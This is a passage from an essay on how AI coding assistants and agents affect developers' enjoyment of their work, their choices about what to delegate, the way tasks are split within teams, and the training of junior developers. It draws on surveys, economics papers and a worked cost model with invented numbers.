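Experience made a large difference. Averaged over all the statements, people with at least five years of programming experience rated working with AI 0.64 points lower than working without it. People with less experience rated it 0.10 points lower, a gap small enough to be chance. Most of the less experienced group had spent two years or less programming without AI, so they may not miss it. The more experienced group may also remember working without AI as better than it was.

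The sample is small, with 14 people in the less experienced group, and includes nine students. It came from one university and several online communities whose members probably have stronger opinions about AI than most developers. Mali and colleagues also did not ask whether people were satisfied. Losing deep focus would bother someone who programs for pleasure, but it may not bother a developer who mainly wants to get home on time.

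Some of the fear about AI seems exaggerated. Nine more people who had never programmed with AI expected it to be considerably worse than users said it was. For example, they thought they would write less original code and fix fewer bugs themselves, while users reported almost no change in either. But they may avoid AI because they dislike it, so this doesn't prove that trying it would change their minds.

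### When other people save the time

A developer who hands over tests and documentation may enjoy the week more while a colleague enjoys it less. Surveys that ask each person how AI affects their own work can miss the effect on colleagues. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, two websites where programmers discuss their work. "AI slop" means low-quality material produced with AI, with little effort and usually in large quantities.

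Many of the complaints came from reviewers. One team of six received 30 pull requests a day. A reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", because the colleague who submitted it apparently hadn't read it. If so, the colleague saved time by leaving the checking to the reviewer.

Others complained about their own work. One developer who liked writing code questioned the point of saving an hour or two on it, only to spend that time cleaning up AI's code, which they didn't like at all. Ana's average falls to 2.675 because she makes the same trade of coding for review. Another developer could find "pieces of brilliance" in a colleague's flawed code but nothing to appreciate in AI slop.

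Baltes and colleagues selected discussions that contained the phrase "ai slop", and left out one thread because it was about using AI successfully. The posts therefore show what developers complain about, but not how common the complaints are. They also date from 2025, and today's agents make fewer of the mistakes they describe. But better agents won't necessarily help reviewers if they also make it easier to submit 30 pull requests a day.

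### Developers who like the new work better

Ana's disappointing weeks all depend on her disliking review. Suppose she hands over both the chores and the coding, as in the last row of her table, but spends the 12 hours directing an agent instead of reviewing code. If she rates that work 3.5, her average will be 3.125, the same as before she used AI. If she rates it 4, her average will be 3.275, so she will be better off even though she writes much less code herself.

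Some developers would probably rate working with AI highly. Vella and Blincoe's participants often said that AI made them more willing to take on unfamiliar work. One felt more confident picking up new tools, even those without documentation for beginners. For such a person, an hour with an AI assistant may replace an hour of being stuck, with little loss of craft. Others enjoyed getting a first version working in hours instead of days.

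Brandebusemeyer and colleagues also cite Ngwenyama and colleagues, who found that GitHub Copilot made developers more satisfied, less frustrated and more likely to feel that they were flourishing at work. The SAP developers didn't report this last benefit, but they did feel less frustrated and stressed when programming with Copilot. The experienced developers whom Huang and colleagues studied were positive about working with agents too.

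Some developers in METR's later trial didn't want to work without AI, which may be another sign that handing over tasks made them more satisfied. Their reluctance doesn't prove they were happier, because people can come to depend on a tool without enjoying it. But the trial offered paid work without AI, which would probably have appealed to them if they had missed writing everything by hand.

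## How does this change who does what?

A developer deciding whether to hand a task to AI weighs the tedium of doing it against the trouble of explaining it and checking the result. Her employer pays for the time and suffers from the mistakes, but doesn't feel the tedium. A small calculation shows when developer and employer would make the same choice, and why developers' likes and dislikes should matter less as AI improves.

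### A cost rule for one task

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, since nobody has measured these costs.

Doing a task herself costs Ana t(w + d), where t is the number of minutes the task takes, w is what a minute of her time is worth, and d is how much she dislikes each minute. If she enjoys the work, d is negative.

Delegating the task costs her m(w + r) + pL, where m is the minutes she spends instructing the AI and checking its work, r is how much she dislikes each of those minutes, p is the chance that she misses an error, and L is what the error would cost.

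Let w be 1, so that every term is in minutes of ordinary working time. Ana has a test to write and a feature to build, and each would take her 30 minutes. She dislikes writing the test (d = 0.5) and enjoys building the feature (d = −0.5). Using AI for either task would take 25 minutes of her attention, which she mildly dislikes giving (r = 0.2). Missed errors add 5 minutes on average, perhaps because one time in twenty she lets through a fault that takes 100 minutes to fix.

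| | Doing it by hand | Delegating it |
|---|---|---|
| The test, for Ana | 30 × 1.5 = 45 | 25 × 1.2 + 5 = 35 |
| The feature, for Ana | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 25 × 1.2 + 5 = 35 |
| Either task, for her employer | 30 | 25 + 5 = 30 |

Ana gives the test to the AI and keeps the feature for herself, although the AI is equally good at both. Her employer measures only time and errors, so it doesn't mind which one she delegates.

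Now suppose the AI improves until it needs only 5 minutes of her attention. Delegating then costs Ana 5 × 1.2 + 5 = 11, less than the 15 it costs her to build the feature by hand, so she delegates the feature too. She still enjoys building features, but not enough to spend an extra 25 minutes on one.

The next table shows the choices as the AI needs less and less attention.

| Minutes of attention | Cost to Ana of delegating | The test | The feature | What the employer prefers |
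|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 53 | By hand | By hand | Both by hand |
| 30 | 41 | Delegate | By hand | Both by hand |
| 25 | 35 | Delegate | By hand | No preference |
| 15 | 23 | Delegate | By hand | Delegate both |
| 5 | 11 | Delegate | Delegate | Delegate both |

Ana's taste affects which of the two tasks she delegates only when the AI needs between about 8 and 33 minutes. If it needs more, she does both by hand, and if it needs less, she delegates both.

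Ana and her employer disagree in two situations. When the AI needs 30 minutes, she delegates a test that her employer would rather she wrote herself, because she accepts a slower method to avoid a dull job. When it needs 15 minutes, her employer wants her to delegate the feature, but she wants to write it herself. The employer would gain 10 minutes if she delegated it, but Ana would lose 15 minutes' worth of enjoyment and take on 3 minutes' worth of irritation, so together they would be worse off by the equivalent of 8 minutes. An employer who ignores her enjoyment won't notice that loss unless she asks for more money or leaves.

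The rule fits the broad trend in the surveys. In 2024, JetBrains' respondents were far more willing to delegate writing tests than writing new features, and by mid-2026 agents were producing nearly half of professional developers' code. The rule may also help explain why, in 2024, developers' enjoyment of writing features was almost unrelated to their willingness to delegate it. If AI then needed too much attention to be worth using on a whole feature, even developers who disliked the work would have kept it. But hardly any respondents disliked it, which could also explain the result.

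The choice to delegate also depends on how serious an error could be. Suppose Ana finds deployment as unpleasant as testing, and if she delegates it, there is a one in fifty chance that she misses a fault that takes 50 hours to fix. Errors then take up 60 minutes on average. Even if the AI needs only 5 minutes of her attention, delegating comes to more than an hour, against 45 minutes by hand. That would explain why 79% of developers in Stack Overflow's poll had no plans to use AI for deployment, even though they found it frustrating. Developers who don't have to fix their own errors would have less reason to hold back. This is one reason they might delegate tests too readily, since a fault that a bad test hides may not surface until a colleague is working on the code.

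### Comparative advantage

The rule covers one person and one task, but a team also has to decide who does what. Economists approach that question with comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work for which they give up the least.

Suppose Ana can build a feature or write a test in 30 minutes. Ben, who has just joined, needs 120 minutes for a feature and 40 for a test. Ana is faster at both, but in the time she takes to write a test she could build a whole feature, while Ben could build only a third of one in the time his test takes. The team therefore does best if Ben writes the tests. For a long time this was a good reason to give newcomers tests and small fixes, apart from what they learned.

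With an agent that needs 5 minutes of Ana's attention, delegating a test takes 10 minutes of the team's time, counting errors. Ben's 40 minutes of work on a test now save Ana 10 minutes instead of 30. He is as quick as before, but his work on tests is worth a third as much to the team.

Ana and Ben have less time than the agent, so they should focus on where they add most to what it would do alone, such as deciding what happens when a customer enters a 150 percent voucher. Freund and Mann reach a similar conclusion about whole occupations in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. When a machine takes over one task, the remaining tasks become more important, so the effect on a worker's wage depends on how good that worker is at them. The same change could hurt a developer who tests well but explains things badly, and help a colleague with the opposite strengths.

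### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Employers group tasks into jobs because many tasks are easier for the same person to do together. Comparative advantage alone would suggest splitting every job into pieces and giving each piece to whoever does it most cheaply.

An older wave of automation shows why it matters which tasks are left. Tim Harford's *Whose job is safe from AI?* (2025) describes research by the economists Autor and Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both used to spend much of their time spotting discrepancies, compiling tables and doing arithmetic. Computers took over that work in both jobs, yet accounting clerks' wages rose while inventory clerks' wages fell. Accounting clerks had lost the easier part of their job, whereas inventory clerks had lost the skilled part, so more people could do what was left.

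Generative AI could make developers' jobs require more expertise or less. They will require more if AI takes the boilerplate and the simple tests, and less if it takes the programming and leaves people to click "approve". Developers would mostly rather give up the chores, which favours the better outcome, but the cost rule suggests that those preferences won't hold once delegating becomes cheap enough.

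Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on a job depends on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the work. In a weak bundle, AI can take one task while a person does the rest, and the job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be separated, so AI makes the person better at the job without removing them from it. Testing seems to have elements of both. An agent can write the test code for `discount` without Ana, but the expected result depends on what the shop intends, which she knows from her other work. Similarly, an agent can document what the code does, but explaining the reason for it is harder to separate from the developer's other work.

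The bundle of tasks in a job can also grow. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which splitting work between people adds effort, because whoever receives it has to reconstruct what the last person did. AI that makes this easier can change which tasks belong to which job without automating any of them. For example, if Ana can ask an assistant how the payment code works, she may fix a fault there herself instead of passing it to the payments team.

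There is some early evidence of new bundles of tasks in freelance work. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, studied job postings on Upwork, a site where businesses hire freelancers. Postings that involved AI asked for slightly more tasks than others and more often combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI. The researchers work for Upwork and OpenAI, which both benefit if AI seems to create broader and better-paid projects.

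Their figures also give little sign that testing is disappearing as paid work. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, quality-assurance testing grew by 0.58 percentage points to 8.7% of all postings, while web development's share fell by 1.98 points. These are shares, so they don't show whether the number of testing jobs rose. Some clients probably wanted people to try out an app on real phones, which is different from writing unit tests.

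### Why agents take whole runs of work

The cost rule treats each task separately, but an agent often writes the code, the tests and the description in one go. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. In the model, when AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result, so checking takes the same effort however long the chain is.

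In a simplified example with invented numbers, a change to the shop involves writing code, then tests, then documentation. Checking AI's work takes Ana 10 minutes, and each step that AI does adds an average of 2 minutes of repairs. She can write the tests by hand in 10 minutes, slightly less than the 12 they would take with AI.

| Arrangement | Code | Tests | Documentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
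| Ana writes the tests | 10 + 2 | 10 | 10 + 2 | 34 minutes |
| AI does all three steps | 2 | 2 | 2, then one check of 10 | 16 minutes |

Considered alone, the tests should stay with Ana, because they are the one step she does better. But if she writes them, she has to check the code before she starts and the documentation after she finishes. Keeping the tests therefore takes 18 extra minutes, although simple comparative advantage would have her keep them. Her enjoyment of the step doesn't make up for this, since at d = −0.5 it is worth only 5 minutes.

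Chaining can also make change come in jumps. Small improvements in AI may not change how people work until long chains become reliable enough, and then people delegate several steps at once. Developers may therefore have gone from delegating tests to delegating whole features faster than their feelings about either task changed.

Demirer and colleagues checked the idea against data on which tasks in many occupations people already do with AI. Steps done by AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance, and the same kind of step was more likely to go to AI when neighbouring steps did. For much of this analysis, a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. The researchers got similar results with processes that practitioners had put in order, but neither set of results shows that chaining caused the pattern.

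In the model, checking a long chain of steps takes no more effort than checking the last one. For software, that single check at the end is the weak point. If the agent builds the same misunderstanding into its code and its tests, the tests will pass, so Ana can't rely on the last result alone.

### What developers did with Copilot

The largest study of how AI changes developers' mix of work concerns an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as people typed. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) tracked 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. GitHub gave free Copilot access to maintainers of popular open-source projects, using a secret ranking with a cutoff. Maintainers just on either side of the cutoff should have been much alike, so differences between them probably came from free access. The main estimates use this comparison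 within a subset of 50,032 maintainers.

For developers with free access, coding made up 5.4 percentage points more of their recorded activity, and project management made up 10 points less. Project management here included discussing and assigning reported problems and reviewing other people's changes. Earlier surveys cited by Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that open-source developers prefer coding to such work, so the shift matched their preferences.

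This differs from delegating a disliked task, because Copilot made coding quicker and people responded by doing more of it. They could have done more or less project management as a result, and they did less. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret this as people using Copilot to solve problems they would once have raised with others.

But the size of the effect is hard to believe, although its direction is more credible. Only about 16% of the maintainers used Copilot in the first year, and near the cutoff, free access raised the share from about 10% to 16%. If the whole effect came from the extra 6% who used Copilot because it was free, an average fall of 10 points would require each of them to cut project management by about 160 points, which is impossible because it made up only about 40% of activity to begin with. The estimated effects shrank after the first year, to around 2.5% for coding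 and 8% for project management.

The study can't show whether developers handed tests or documentation to AI either. It counted actions on GitHub rather than hours, and the researchers classed changes to a project's files as coding, which normally includes new tests and README edits. It also covered only public projects, and 45.5% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer had no public activity.

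People with free access also collaborated with far fewer others, which may have moved some of the coordination elsewhere. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) compared projects whose developers used Copilot with projects whose developers didn't, from January 2021 to December 2022. Code contributions rose by 5.9%, but discussing and merging each one took 8% longer. More people joined these discussions, and each said more.

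These results are compatible because Hoffmann and colleagues measured how individuals divided their activity, while Song and colleagues measured how long the project needed to agree on a change. One developer can spend less of the week on coordination while the project as a whole needs more of it. Both studies cover a tool that completed lines of code. An agent that opens thirty pull requests a day could add much more coordination work.

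### What workers want and what AI can do

Under the cost rule, AI can be good at work that people enjoy. A Stanford University survey suggests this is common. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers how much they would want AI to do each of their tasks for them, assuming it could do so completely. Another 52 people who had built AI agents rated how well AI could do the same tasks. The ratings, collected from January to May 2025, cover 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

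| | AI can do it, according to the experts | AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | 43% of tasks ("green light") | 13% ("R&D opportunity") |
| Workers don't want it automated | 32% ("red light") | 13% ("low priority") |

Workers' desire for automation was only weakly correlated with AI's abilities (0.17). They tended to want it less for tasks they enjoyed, but this correlation was also weak (−0.28), similar to the one JetBrains found among developers for tests and documentation. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, cited in 69% of favourable answers, compared with 47% for repetitiveness.

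The shares will have moved since early 2025, because AI has improved. If it could do every task on the list and workers' wishes stayed the same, the "red light" group would grow from 32% to 44%. But their wishes may change. In the cost rule, Ana gives up the feature even though she enjoys it as much as before, and she might well tell a survey that she didn't want it automated.

The experts rated computer programmers as one of 16 occupations in which AI could do most tasks with no human involvement. That rating was generous for early 2025, when the experienced developers in METR's first trial were 19% slower with AI. It also doesn't cover software developers, whom US job statistics list separately from programmers. By contrast, the experts judged that most tasks of information technology project managers need a person's input.

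In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the more worrying claim that tasks that give workers happiness or a sense of agency may be the most exposed to AI. They counted a task as exposed if patents suggested that AI could perform it or greatly speed it up. Exposed tasks scored higher on novelty, happiness and freedom in how to do the work, while less exposed tasks involved more personal contact and emotional awareness.

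Whether developers enjoy a task doesn't determine whether AI can take it over. Many developers love writing code, but it suits AI because people can break it into steps and check it against clear rules. They would also rather keep mentoring, which is hard for AI to take over. A developer who hoped to hand off tests and spend more time writing features may find that AI can do both.

But the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks, apparently in the same survey that Ghia and colleagues used to show that workers want AI for pointless tasks. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker, and the main results rest on those ratings. They counted differences as small as 0.1 on a five-point scale as meaningful. When they repeated the analysis with only human ratings, six of the seven differences held up, but the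 link with creativity didn't.

A task's exposure to AI also doesn't show who will end up doing it. AI that speeds up an enjoyable task can lead people to do more of it, as the Copilot study suggests. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) adds that these scores treat tasks as separate, which makes them inaccurate for jobs where AI takes over several consecutive steps. It also cites a study of job postings in 39 countries, in which automation predicted wage stagnation and job loss only when it lowered the expertise a job required.

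### When the employer decides

Surveys of what developers want matter less if other people decide which tasks AI takes on. According to Ranjit and colleagues, managers, software vendors and technical teams usually make that decision, often under pressure to be more efficient. At the company that made AI use compulsory, AI ended up writing most of developers' code, whether or not they would have chosen that.

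Under the cost rule, a mandate makes no difference to a test that Ana dislikes, because she would delegate it anyway. It does make a difference to the feature if the agent needs 15 minutes, because then she delegates the feature only if she has to. Once the agent needs only 5, she delegates it by choice, so the disagreement disappears even though her tastes haven't changed. In JetBrains' 2026 survey, agents wrote an average of 84% of the code for "agentic coders". A developer with that average may have reached this point, or may work for someone who insists on delegation.

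A mandate can also waste time while AI is still poor, for example when the agent needs 40 minutes of attention for a 30-minute task. Managers may not find out if they measure how much people use the tool. Developers aren't reliable judges either, since those in METR's trial believed they had been faster when they had been slower.

In economist Fahn's model of employment contracts, workers who can adopt AI on their own may do so even when it leaves both them and their employer worse off. When the employer needs their cooperation to adopt it, workers resist most strongly if AI threatens the extra rewards of a good job. The model concerns pay and incentives, but enjoyable work could be one of those rewards for developers. If so, they should object least to losing documentation and most to losing design, which is the order in which they say they would give them up.

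### What junior developers lose

The cost rule leaves out what people learn by doing a task. To write a test for `discount`, a newcomer has to read the function, work out what the shop intends and think about what could go wrong. A small fix takes them through the rest of the process, up to code review, where a colleague may explain why the change won't do. Economists who model careers often assume that people build skill this way, by doing tasks slightly beyond their current ability.

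Ben needs 40 minutes to write a test and dislikes it as much as Ana does, so the work counts as 40 × 1.5 = 60 minutes to him. He would need longer than Ana to check the agent's version, say 15 minutes, and would miss more errors, losing 10 minutes to them on average. Delegating therefore counts as 15 × 1.2 + 10 = 28 minutes. He should write the test by hand only if he expects the lesson to be worth more than 32 minutes to him. Delegating would save his employer only 15 minutes, so the employer benefits from him writing it by hand if the lesson is worth more than 15 minutes to the company.

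So the employer has a reason to make Ben practise even when he would rather not. But it benefits only if he stays, and his next employer will get some of what he learns. As AI improves, practising means giving up a larger time saving. If the agent needs 5 minutes of Ben's attention, the lesson has to be worth 44 minutes to him and 25 to his employer.

Some experiments suggest that beginners can finish work with AI without learning much from it. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found that AI tends to help inexperienced people most on simple tasks in controlled trials. Part of that gain may come from "passive pasting", where people submit what AI wrote without changing it. Most of the experiments the review covered used simple, well-defined tasks and measured the quality or speed of the work, which doesn't show whether someone could later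 do the task alone.

Companies may also hire fewer junior developers. In the same review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%. In Denmark, the effects on workers were below 1%. The difference could reflect how companies use AI, how easily they can change their staff, or how researchers measured adoption. Companies that adopted AI early may also have had other reasons to hire fewer young people.

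There are theoretical reasons to expect a decline. In Gans's model, keeping tasks bundled together can protect the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated work. On Ana's team, she would keep her job because she knows what the tests should check, and the company wouldn't replace Ben when he left. That would be sensible for one company, but if every company did it, there would eventually be fewer people with Ana's knowledge to hire. Training is like documentation in that whoever pays for it doesn't receive all the benefit.

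Open-source projects show a milder version of the same pattern. Song and colleagues found that Copilot raised contributions more for core developers, who know the project and control its code, than for occasional contributors. Changes from occasional contributors also took even longer to discuss and merge. Copilot doesn't supply the project knowledge that newcomers lack. The core developers weren't necessarily better programmers, so their advantage came from familiarity with the project, which people used to build through small fixes.

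Other evidence is more encouraging for juniors. In the Copilot study, developers with fewer followers, less experience on GitHub or a less central role shifted more towards coding than their more established peers, which could give them more practice. People with free access also tried about 22% more new programming languages. Ye (2025), who studied the open-source work of developers at US public companies, found that seniors became more productive at coding after Copilot's launch, while juniors created more valuable projects. Ye argues that code is now a weaker signal of a person's ability, so juniors who want to impress employers turn to more creative work.

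On that view, tests and small fixes were a slow apprenticeship that juniors can now skip. AI can also explain unfamiliar code at any hour without making a beginner feel foolish. But Ye measured the value of the projects rather than how well the juniors understood them, and the public companies had already hired these people, so we can learn little from this evidence about someone who can't get a first job.

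This doesn't mean juniors must write every test by hand. Deciding what result a test should expect probably teaches them most, so Ben could do that part, explain his answers to Ana, and let the agent write the test code. If a test then failed, he would have to find out whether the agent or his own understanding was wrong. This would take more of his time than pasting in the agent's tests, and some of Ana's, so his employer has to be willing to pay for that time.
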